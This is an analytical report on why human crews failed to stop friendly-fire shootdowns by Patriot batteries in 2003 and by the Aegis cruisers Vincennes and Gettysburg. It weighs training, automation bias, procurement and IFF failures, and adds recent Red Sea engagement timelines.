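The Patriot crews of 2003 were at their consoles and could abort a missile in flight. In the Tornado's case, they also had about a minute to decide. Investigators and researchers give three main explanations for why nobody stopped the shots. Some point to the crews, who had to watch screens for long periods and had learned to trust the software. Others blame the way the Army bought that software. Still others blame failed IFF and missing communications, which left crews with little evidence to contradict what they saw on their screens.

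| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Human factors | Crews accept false labels even when they have the time and evidence to question them. Better-trained crews stop more wrong shots. |
| Software procurement | The faults show up in tests years earlier and nobody fixes them. Even skilled crews struggle to compensate. |
| Failed IFF and missing links | Wrong shots happen where identification or communications break down. Crews with another source of information hold fire. |

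More than one explanation can be true of the same accident. The Register's (2004) summary of the British findings on the Tornado mentioned an IFF failure, missing equipment and "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology".

### Boredom, panic and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked in an email how to make operators vigilant at the right moment when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached the Army Research Laboratory, and its director forwarded the question to Hawley, who thought the shootdowns had been likely ever since the Army began relying on automatic mode.

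Vane's question combines two problems that psychologists had studied for decades. People are bad at watching a display where almost nothing happens, because staying alert is tiring and stressful. They are also slow to take over a task that a machine has been doing. An operator who has not been following each track must first work out what is in the sky, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness. Hawley thinks the "minute of panic" was the crew rushing to regain it.

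Vane also complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". This is close to what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe the resulting "Catch-22", in which designers automate a task because the computer does it better than people, then ask people to notice when the computer is wrong.

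Patriot labeled nearly every aircraft correctly, so trusting it may have seemed reasonable to its crews. Most of its missile labels could still have been wrong, because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Suppose the software correctly labeled the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged in the war, but mislabeled an aircraft as a missile on one in 4,000 of the 41,000 coalition sorties. It would then have produced about ten false missile labels, so more than half of its missile labels would have been wrong. The error rate is invented, but it shows why a crew's general experience with the software was a poor guide to whether to trust the rare label that called for a shot.

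### The Army Research Laboratory's project

Hawley's team spent most of the summer and fall of 2004 on what became the Patriot Vigilance project. They read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train and operate. Vane wanted to know how the Army's air defense branch had reached a point where the accidents were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of them.

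The team's explanation starts with "undisciplined automation", which Hawley defines as automating functions without enough regard for the effect on the people who use them. Operators get whatever tasks the machine cannot handle. For Patriot, designers and testers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that operators would make up for this but never tested whether they could, and their training did not include information about the problem.

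Hawley summarizes the culture that crews learned as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army's board of inquiry criticized their training for "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal" for people with so little preparation. The drills taught crews to carry out procedures smoothly, which could make them feel ready for combat even if they had never practiced handling a doubtful identification.

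The standard the board meant was the basic crew certification, which people the laboratory interviewed called a "learners permit". A certified crew could handle situations that were what they seemed, but might struggle with more ambiguous ones. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at any complex activity. The figure is a general rule and does not come from measurements of Patriot crews, but it suggests that the Army was asking a lot of the inexperienced people it often put at the battery and battalion consoles.

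An Army briefing from before the laboratory's project supports part of this account. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the briefing said that Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

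The laboratory did not put most of the blame on the crews, who had largely done what the Army had taught them to do. Hawley also criticized his own profession, human factors. For about 20 years, the Army's human factors specialists had assessed details of Patriot such as its controls and display symbols, but their reports did not discuss the growing difficulty of supervising the software. Evaluators often described operators' mistakes in tests as isolated training problems to be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

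Vane's question made one limitation of the project hard to ignore. Hawley's team started from two known accidents and worked backward to their causes. This method can produce a convincing chain of events, but it cannot measure how much each event mattered or show how often similar crews had correctly rejected a false track.

### What Hawley had warned of

Hawley's 1992 working paper is often treated as the strongest evidence that the Army could have foreseen the problem. Hawley recalls that a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The published version, by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, appeared two years after the shootdowns, so it cannot by itself establish what the original paper contained.

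In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, a report on work he did between October 1992 and September 1993, Hawley (1994) named Patriot as a system whose operators had become supervisors of a computer. He gave lost situation awareness and decaying skills as the two main dangers of badly designed automation. When something abnormal happened, he wrote, an operator might be slow to notice it and take too long to decide what to do.

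Hawley's partial remedy was to let operators hand tasks to the computer when they were busy and take them back later, and he was helping to build a simulator to study such arrangements. But he admitted that researchers did not know how to keep people meaningfully involved without losing some of the benefits of automation or introducing new kinds of error. So the Army had a clear warning before 2003 and good reason to study the problem and train for it, but no proven design to adopt.

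### Did procurement set the crews up to fail?

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks for the cause in how the Pentagon buys software, years before a crew uses it. He argues that the Pentagon usually follows a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users have little say until the final tests. By then, changing the basic design is expensive and slow.

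One of Ding's examples is an early Patriot control interface that Hawley had tested with users. Hawley told him it was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. Ding argues that closer contact between programmers and crews could have exposed that mistaken assumption.

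Ding's argument fits the Tornado accident well. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers had not corrected the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. Ding thinks earlier and more frequent feedback from users could have led to classification rules that crews could adapt to a particular enemy's missiles. The British inquiry also concluded that the criteria should have been narrower and based on Iraq's actual weapons.

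The F/A-18 accident fits less well. Ding accepts that false tracks caused by several radars working close together look more like a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that arises from unexpected interactions in a complex system. But Patriot units in Kuwait and Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, so the problem was not entirely unexpected by April 2003. Warning other units might have helped even if nobody could fix the software in time.

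The procurement argument calls for caution for two reasons. First, much of Ding's evidence on Patriot comes from Hawley's publications and an interview with him, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Second, more feedback from users helps only if the users see the problem. By Hawley's account, Patriot's users in the 1990s believed the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and they went along with the developers' lack of urgency. If the developers had consulted them more often, the users might have asked for faster engagements.

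### Little evidence against the screen

Operators need a reason to doubt a false label before they can reject it. The most direct reason is a friendly reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, but the encrypted IFF system, Mode 4, "performed very poorly" in 2003, according to the Defense Science Board. It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that this had never produced enough determination to fix it.

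A second opinion from outside the battery could also have given crews reason for doubt. The board found that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft largely lacked the links and software to share and compare their tracks, although commanders tended to assume they were doing so. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone". In its 2003 briefing, the Army also called for a way for air defense controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

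With so many aircraft flying, even very rare failures could be deadly. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose, for illustration, that there were three million observations, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to a mistaken shot. On average there would be three such shots, and the chance of at least one would be about 95 percent. Two shootdowns could therefore have happened even if crews usually made good decisions.

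But more links do not always help. Matching reports from two batteries before the F/A-18 shootdown only made operators more confident in the mistake. A link to a different kind of sensor, or to someone who knew the aircraft's flight plan, would have been more useful.

### How the explanations fit together

A simple model shows why the explanations are hard to separate. Let *F* be the number of false labels that would lead to a shot if nobody intervened. Let *i* be the share of cases in which the crew has information that reveals the mistake, and *a* the share of those in which the crew understands it and acts in time. The number of wrong shots is then

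*F* × (1 − *i* × *a*)

Suppose *F* is 10, and *i* and *a* are both 0.3. The crew then stops about one of the ten wrong shots. If better training alone raises *a* to 0.9, the crew stops about three. It also stops about three if better IFF and communications alone raise *i* to 0.9. With both improvements, it stops about eight. Better software can reduce *F* directly, so that fewer mistakes reach the crew.

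The numbers are invented, but the model helps show where Ding and Hawley disagree. Ding doubts that even more experienced operators could have made the accidents much less likely, because they had too little time and information to overrule the software. In the model, this view means that training could not raise *a* far in the time available, and would have achieved little anyway while *i* was low. Hawley puts more weight on expertise but agrees that crews also need adequate information. Both also agree that development decisions made years earlier had left crews with a very difficult job.

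Their disagreement depends partly on how long the crews had to decide. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the crew in the Tornado accident had less than 10 seconds to decide whether to engage, whereas the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. The two may have been timing different parts of the engagement. Even an expert could do little more in 10 seconds than accept or reject the label, but a minute would have given the crew time to look at the flight data and perhaps call through the neighboring battery. The British figure is probably more reliable, because it comes from a detailed inquiry into this one accident, while Hawley mentions his in passing.

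### Does a poorly trained crew make the system automatic?

Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that poorly trained operators and extensive automation "can result in" a system that is fully automated in practice. By 2017 he was making the stronger claim that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". If he is right, requiring such a crew to approve each shot should make little difference, because the crew will approve almost anything the software recommends.

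The Tornado shootdown supports him. A person probably ordered that shot, but the result was the same as if the software had fired by itself. The F/A-18 shootdown is weaker evidence, because the tactical director apparently never meant to approve a shot. Better training might have helped the director remember which mode was on, but losing track of the mode is a different mistake from approving a bad recommendation.

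Other events from the same war count against the stronger version. According to Riggs, Alpha Battery's officers held fire on White's wingman, and Echo Battery's officers held fire on fifteen supposed missiles the next day. These officers belonged to the same battalion and had presumably had similar training. Alpha had more time than Echo had on the night of the shootdown, and Echo's officers had just learned how badly the system could fail. More time or a recent reason to doubt the system could evidently make a crew much less compliant, even without better training.

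Hawley's claim is also hard to test because he has come to doubt that anyone can say what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision. If no crew counts as adequately trained, every supervised system is automatic in practice, and the claim can't be used to distinguish good crews from bad ones. A fair test would give crews with different amounts of training the same false tracks, information and time, and count how many tracks they rejected. On the evidence from 2003, approval by a poorly trained crew still has some value as a safeguard, but much less than it appears to, especially when time is short.

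### What the Army changed

Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. The Army also added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. It replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby. With Weapon Safe on, an order to ready the launchers should no longer be enough to fire a missile.

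The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the small crews in the vans to a new Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post. The center was similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis ship. A larger team with more information might be more likely to notice a mistake, but it might also take longer to decide, so testers had to find out whether it could still act in time against ballistic missiles.

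Training was harder to reform. The laboratory and the air defense school ran a trial in which expert instructors gave soldiers from a Patriot unit repeated practice with feedback, to develop their judgment as well as teach them procedure. The results were positive, and units could then acquire the extra training equipment. But there was "little follow-up" on the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. By 2017 the Army had still not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they were proficient.

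### What later tests found

From the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006, Hawley's team watched a Patriot unit prepare for a test of Post-Deployment Build 6, new software that the Army had developed largely to fix the problems of 2003. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required level of performance. In the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost connections. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the training standard provided.

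The test showed that the combination of new software and existing training was still unsafe, but it could not show which of the two contributed more to the problem. Hawley acknowledges that when crews in a test are poorly prepared, nobody can tell whether a failure comes from the crew or the system. Testers also rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the test easier than combat might be.

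The request to release the software to units mostly left out the human problems. Hawley attributes this partly to the independent evaluator's limited authority. The evaluator could require the program manager to produce a plan for fixing equipment faults found in tests, but could not make the commands responsible for training respond when told that tests had exposed poor training.

A later test led to a similar finding by Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of testing, who was not part of Hawley's team. Hawley's 2011 article quotes him as writing that Patriot required operator expertise "that exceeds the current Army training standard". The Army tested the next major version, Build 7, between May 2012 and January 2013, according to DOT&E. Four years later, Hawley said that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, but he did not say which tests.

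### Crews in 2025 and 2026

Recent public evidence mostly covers workload and staffing, so it gives little basis for judging how well today's crews would handle a false track. In July 2025 General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the service planned to add up to four Patriot battalions to its "most stressed element", according to MilitarySpot's *Army Adds More Patriot Battalions* (2025). More battalions could eventually mean fewer deployments for each crew and more time to train. At first, though, the Army will have to spread its experienced operators and instructors across more units.

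The pace increased in 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes Army air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defense fight in the nation's history. Crews gain experience from this, but shooting down missiles may not make them better at recognizing friendly aircraft. A long focus on ballistic missiles after the 1991 war weakened that skill.

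The Army is also changing the jobs in Patriot units. In April 2026 it announced a new job, 14W, for soldiers who find and repair faults in air defense systems (U.S. Army, *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W*, 2026). Two months later, *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the job would merge two existing Patriot specialties and cover both operating and maintaining the system. Task & Purpose reported that the new soldiers would work alongside soldiers in those specialties and might replace some of them. The Army planned to start with about 300 soldiers on October 1, 2026.

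If the new soldiers mainly do repairs, console operators may have more time to practice air battles. If the Army is instead merging the jobs, each soldier will have more to learn and may have less time to practice telling an aircraft from a missile.

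## What do the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns show about Aegis with people deciding?

Aegis cruisers have at least twice destroyed the wrong aircraft after a captain decided to fire. On July 3, 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The computer on the *Vincennes* had accurate data about the airliner, but crew members misreported it to their captain. Faulty equipment was one reason the crew of the *Gettysburg* did not recognize the jets as friendly, although people elsewhere in the strike group knew they were.

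### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The fullest official account of the 1988 shootdown is the Navy investigation that Rear Admiral William Fogarty led that summer. His team had the data tapes from the ship's Aegis computers, so they could compare the crew's recollections with the system's records.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and US commanders afterwards placed more emphasis on a captain's duty to defend the ship. Intelligence reports had warned that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both military and civilian aircraft. On the morning of July 3, the *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle with Iranian patrol boats.

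In Iranian local time, the main events were:

1. **10:17.** Flight 655 takes off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detects it almost at once, about 47 nautical miles away.
2. **The next few minutes.** An operator receives a civilian IFF reply and checks a list of airline flights, but does not find a match. Someone then reports a military IFF reply, and word spreads that the aircraft is an F-14. The ship begins sending radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor.
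3. **About 10:21.** Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors that he intends to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer suggests that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledges the remark. One of the ship's two guns jams, and the ship turns so sharply to use the other that loose equipment falls around the combat information center.
4. **About 10:23.** The aircraft passes 20 nautical miles and Rogers holds his fire. An operator begins calling out that it is descending toward the ship.
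5. **10:24.** Rogers turns the firing key, and the ship launches two missiles when the aircraft is about 10 nautical miles away.

Rogers had about 220 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. That is close to the 230 seconds in the earlier invented example of a single aircraft, where speed alone gave little reason for automatic fire.

The tapes contradicted the crew on almost every point that made the aircraft look dangerous:

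| In the last minutes | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement | Climbing steadily since takeoff | Descending |
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| IFF | Mode 3, with a civilian code | Mode 2, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The military IFF reply could plausibly have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the operator could have mistaken it for the airliner's. Operators queried aircraft by placing a small electronic window over a location, and the window did not follow a moving track by itself. The operator's window stayed over Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds after the airliner had left.

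The reported descent is harder to explain, because the tapes never show one. Later analysts, among them Kristen Dotterway in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, pointed to a change of track number. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474. When the ships' data link matched that track with one from the frigate USS *Sides*, the airliner's number changed to 4131, and 4474 went to a distant aircraft that was descending. Someone who then asked about 4474 could have received data on that aircraft instead of the airliner. This might explain one mistaken report, but probably not a series of them from an operator who was following the airliner.

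### Which setting was in use?

According to Fogarty's investigation, Rogers himself chose the target, set the range at which he would fire, held off, and then turned the key. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, says in *Wired for War* (2009) that Aegis was in semi-automatic mode. Both accounts are inconsistent with Auto-Special.

The tapes show that the computer had the correct altitude, speed and civilian code, and the F-14 label came from people. This fits badly with the common use of the shootdown as an example of automation bias, and with Singer, who also writes that nobody in the crew was willing to challenge the computer. A crew member who trusted the computer's altitude over a colleague's report would have had a good reason to object. The military IFF reply fits automation bias better, because an operator apparently accepted it without checking where the window was pointing.

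### Stress or design?

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had distorted the crew's reports. He thought that once operators believed the aircraft was an F-14, at least one of them had made an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which he called "scenario fulfillment". The operators expected an F-14 before the false reports that the aircraft was descending, which supports his view.

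In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that software procurement contributed to the *Vincennes* shootdown, as he does for the Patriot accidents. He objects to investigations that clear the software because it met its specifications, since he thinks software can also fail by not meeting its users' needs. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage. That is a reason to examine early design, but a figure about aviation can't establish what caused the *Vincennes* error.

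The displays are better evidence for Ding's argument. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched showed the airliner's position and course but not its altitude. The altitude appeared as a number on a small console display, with no arrow or label to show whether the aircraft was climbing. To tell, an operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two during a gun battle. Fogarty recommended changing how Aegis displayed altitude, so the design is hard to dismiss as irrelevant.

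The experience of the frigate *Sides* weakens any explanation based on design alone. Its captain, David Carlson, followed the same aircraft with less advanced equipment and judged that it was not a threat, based on its flight path, the absence of fighter radar signals, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His ship was not fighting patrol boats at the time, so the comparison also fits Fogarty's emphasis on stress.

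Stress and expectation explain better than the design why an operator called out a descent that was not happening. The design helps explain why nobody in a room full of officers corrected the call for the last minute or so. If the large screen had shown an arrow for the climb, the operator might still have made the mistake, but everyone else could have seen that the aircraft was climbing.

### Would a doctrine statement have fired?

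Scharre sees the *Vincennes* as a case where more automation might have helped. He argues that Aegis, running well-written doctrine statements, would not have fired at the airliner. The computer had the right altitude and was not subject to stress.

To test this, the table applies three conditions from the invented statement B to Flight 655 and to the two F/A-18s that the *Gettysburg* fired at in 2024. Statement B used Auto-Special against low, fast cruise missiles.

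| Condition in statement B | Flight 655 | First F/A-18 | Second F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300 feet | No, about 12,000 | No, about 2,000 | No, about 5,000 |
| Faster than 450 knots | No, about 380 | No, about 300 | Not public |
| No valid IFF reply | No, it gave a civilian reply | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A track has to meet every condition, so Aegis would not have fired under this rule at any of the three aircraft. To this extent Scharre is right. But the rule is for sea-skimming missiles, and Rogers thought he was facing a fighter. A rule against fighters would have to cover higher altitudes and lower speeds, and it could not safely exempt every aircraft with a civilian IFF code, because a military pilot can transmit one too. A rule that covers more kinds of attackers is also more likely to cover an airliner.

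A rule can also depend on the crew's judgment. Invented statement A, for hostile aircraft approaching the ship, used Auto SM. If the captain had set the statement to Auto-Special instead, the computer would have fired at Flight 655 soon after an operator labeled it hostile. The computer's accurate data on the plane's altitude would have made no difference, since the statement does not mention altitude.

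Automating Rogers's plan would have been worse than what he did, because it would have left less time to correct the mistake. He had announced that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, and a doctrine statement in Auto-Special would have launched missiles at that range. Rogers waited until about 10 nautical miles, which at 380 knots gave the airliner roughly another minute and a half, though nobody used that time to correct the mistake.

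Another problem with Scharre's argument is that doctrine statements do not restrain the crew. The automation would have prevented the shootdown only if Rogers had let it make the decision, or if it had blocked his order or given a clear warning against it. The system would not have needed authority to fire to give a warning such as "target climbing, civilian code".

### The Gettysburg's two missiles

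The *Gettysburg* fired twice even though it had an automatic block on firing at friendly aircraft. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* reports that before any launch, Aegis queried the target in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, and would not fire if it received a correct reply. Kevin Eyer, who wrote it, is a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers.

The cruiser was part of the strike group around the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to counter attacks by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. As the group's air and missile defense commander, *Gettysburg* was responsible for protecting the other ships as well as itself. On the evening of December 21, the carrier's jets struck Houthi targets for the first time. The Houthis retaliated with drones and cruise missiles sooner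 than the crew had expected.

The Navy published its investigation on December 4, 2025, with much of the text blacked out. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, gives the most detailed public timeline drawn from it. These times are in GMT, which was three hours behind local time:

1. **6:15 p.m.** The *Gettysburg* loses Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities. It gets the connection back about three hours later.
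2. **By 9:51 p.m.** All the strike aircraft have landed. Some defensive fighters, refueling jets and a radar aircraft are still flying.
3. **11:23 p.m.** The *Gettysburg* detects two incoming tracks.
4. **11:24 p.m.** The ship announces by radio that it is engaging and fires an SM-2 missile.
5. **About 40 seconds later.** It fires a second missile at the second track.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts the launches about a minute later, between 11:25 and 11:26. In both accounts, the crew had a minute or two from detection to the first shot, much less than Rogers had in 1988.

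The first F/A-18 was flying at 300 knots, had descended to about 2,000 feet, and had already contacted the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members saw the launch and assumed that the target was a drone or cruise missile. When the missile turned toward them, they ejected, and rescuers recovered both. The second jet was about five nautical miles behind. Its pilot used the afterburners to outrun the missile fired at it. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

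A helicopter was approaching the *Gettysburg*'s deck during the engagement, and nobody had told its crew that the ship was about to fire. Shukla reports that the first launch dazzled their night-vision goggles and that the ship fired the second missile while they were still nearby.

### What the crew could not see

The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown" tracks, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Several sources of information that the crew could have used to catch the mistake had failed or were working badly.

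The IFF equipment had the worst problems. Shukla counts an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the ship's log during the previous week. In the last five hours, the IFF failed and needed resetting five times, and the crew did not report this to the strike group. The sailors on watch at the time of the shootdown did not know that IFF was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

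A track's failure to answer IFF is weaker evidence that it is a missile when the equipment is unreliable. Suppose that 90 of every 100 tracks approaching the carrier are friendly and 10 are missiles, which never reply. If IFF misses 1 percent of friendly aircraft, about one friendly track will be silent along with the 10 missiles, so a silent track is very probably a missile. If five outages in five hours last ten minutes each, IFF misses about 17 percent of friendly aircraft. About 15 friendly tracks will then be silent, and a silent track is more likely to be friendly than a missile. The shares and the length of the outages are invented, but under a wide range of numbers, a crew that believed its IFF was working would have drawn the wrong conclusion from silence.

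The radar picture also had a gap. A cruiser switches off part of its radar coverage when a helicopter lands, so that the beam does not harm the helicopter. The *Gettysburg* had part of its coverage off for this reason until shortly before it fired, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. In Eyer's account, at least one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the radar coverage dropped. When the jet reappeared, the ship treated it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer.

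Eyer wrote in February 2025, ten months before the Navy published its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. He blamed three software faults that held up Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare messages. The Navy's later disclosures support part of his account. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected other ships and that the Navy had found more faults in Aegis. The Navy spent more than $55 million on corrections. Only Eyer's sources support the claim that an electronic warfare message about radar emissions was held up.

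If he is right about the Mode 5 replies, the automatic block failed for the same reason as the crew's identification. The block could stop a shot only if the reply reached the part of the system that was checking for it. The two safeguards would then have relied on the same data, giving much less protection than two independent ones.

The jets' speed and altitude may also have been a clue, because 300 knots at 2,000 feet is slow and high for most anti-ship cruise missiles. Public accounts do not establish which figures the crew looked at, or whether the track was steady enough to rely on. The jets' course was little help, because a jet descending to land on a carrier flies toward the ship that a missile would be attacking.

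### Who ordered fire?

Shukla names three positions involved in the engagement: the officer responsible for anti-air warfare, the tactical action officer and the commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges. The investigators held Hodges responsible. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also wrote that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

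Planning was part of the problem. Officers on the carrier controlled the fighters, while the *Gettysburg* controlled missile defense. When the Houthis responded, the carrier's officers reassigned some of the strike jets as defensive fighters. Hodges was surprised and called his superiors to object. His crew had only a few printed slides from the mission briefing, and these did not include the plan for the defensive fighters. The crew later believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

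The ship and the carrier had also rarely practiced together. The *Gettysburg* operated with the strike group on only 7 of the 45 days before the shootdown. A strike group official told investigators that a group exercise longer than two days would have helped, because the staff never had a chance to learn what did not work and try something else. Eyer claims that the ship's performance in training would once have counted as failing. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also mentions the lack of integrated training, but in milder terms.

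Investigators also criticized people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. That reliance is closer to automation bias than anything that happened on the *Vincennes*. But the people on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, which made it hard for them to distrust the display.

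The investigators called the engagement preventable, while Eyer called it "inevitable" once the software faults occurred together. The investigators' conclusion is stronger because, by Eyer's own account, several people had identified the jet correctly, and any of them might have stopped the shot by speaking up more forcefully. But the faults did make the crew's task much harder than the Navy's short public summary, which does not mention them, suggests.

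### Was the shot automatic?

No published account of the investigation identifies the Aegis setting in use or mentions a doctrine statement. The *Gettysburg* report was the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released that day, so the blacked-out passages may cover both.

The indirect evidence suggests that a person approved each shot. Investigators wrote of the captain's "decision to shoot". The ship announced each engagement by radio, and it targeted a third jet without firing. In Auto-Special, the system would have fired on that jet unless the crew intervened, and no account describes them doing so. The system could have been in Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM, so it is unclear how many steps the crew had to take before firing.

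The crew might also have had Identification statements active. These could have reinforced the mistake if they labeled anything descending toward the carrier, or prevented it if they detected the landing pattern. There is no public evidence that either kind was active.

### What approval did and did not prevent

Human approval allowed restraint in both cases. Rogers let the airliner come ten nautical miles closer than he had said he would, and the *Gettysburg* did not fire at the third jet. But approval did not ensure that the person deciding had the best information available. Both captains relied on descriptions put together by other people and machines, without seeing the aircraft themselves. Once an aircraft was described as an F-14 or a cruise missile, firing was a reasonable response to that description.

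In both cases someone nearby had identified the aircraft more accurately. One of Rogers's officers had suggested that it was an airliner, and Carlson, on the *Sides*, had decided that it was harmless. In 2024 the carrier's controllers were in contact with the first jet, and Eyer reports that at least one person on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that it was friendly. A rule that the captain must approve each shot does not require anyone to collect these opinions first.

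The strike group had a second human safeguard. Under command by negation, the *Gettysburg* could act on its own authority, but the admiral and his staff on the carrier could overrule it. So for these shots, the cruiser's captain was in the loop and the carrier's staff were on the loop. The battle watch captain on the carrier gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to a finding quoted in Air Force Times. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio during that time.

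The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The launches were only about 40 seconds apart, and in that time the staff would have had to hear the first announcement, connect the track with a jet that was about to land, and reach the cruiser by voice. The carrier already knew where its jets were, so this was possible, but only if someone had been comparing the carrier's picture with the cruiser's before the first launch. Shukla concludes that command by negation suits a force whose links and IFF are working. He argues that the strike group, with its known faults, needed tighter procedures, such as routes or areas in which the cruiser could not fire without checking with the carrier.

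Like the Patriot accidents, these two cases cannot show how often human approval works. Carlson's correct judgment would probably never have become public if the *Vincennes* had also held its fire.

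## How have crews used these modes in recent wars?

Crews have fired Aegis and Patriot missiles in combat at a record pace since 2023, but hardly anyone has said publicly which mode was on. Captains, operators and generals have said how many seconds they had to respond and how many missiles they had left, which gives some basis for guessing the mode. The few direct claims about automatic fire are mostly second- or third-hand, from people judging other crews.

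### Nine to twenty seconds in the Red Sea

The destroyer USS *Carney* engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in a deployment that ended in May 2024. The Houthis' weapons included anti-ship ballistic missiles, which nobody had used in combat before. The ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said an engagement took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew on watch had to judge whether the missile was coming toward them and whether the ship could intercept it, and make sure nobody was on the open decks.

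Those times are closer to the Semi-Auto shot in Captain Galluch's simulator than to the manual one, so Robertson's crew probably let the computer prepare much of the engagement. It is harder to tell whether the computer also fired. Twenty seconds is enough for a practiced officer to approve a shot at a missile the crew has been expecting, but nine seconds is barely enough. It is also unclear when Robertson started counting. If another ship or a satellite had already reported the launch, the crew could have done some of its thinking beforehand.

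Robertson said he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers, his watch teams and the ship's systems. This suggests that the officers on watch had standing permission to fire, since a sleeping captain could not reach the combat information center in nine seconds. He also spoke of making sure that "the ship is protecting itself", which might refer to Auto-Special or might just be a loose description of the crew's work. Nieberg's article doesn't mention doctrine statements.

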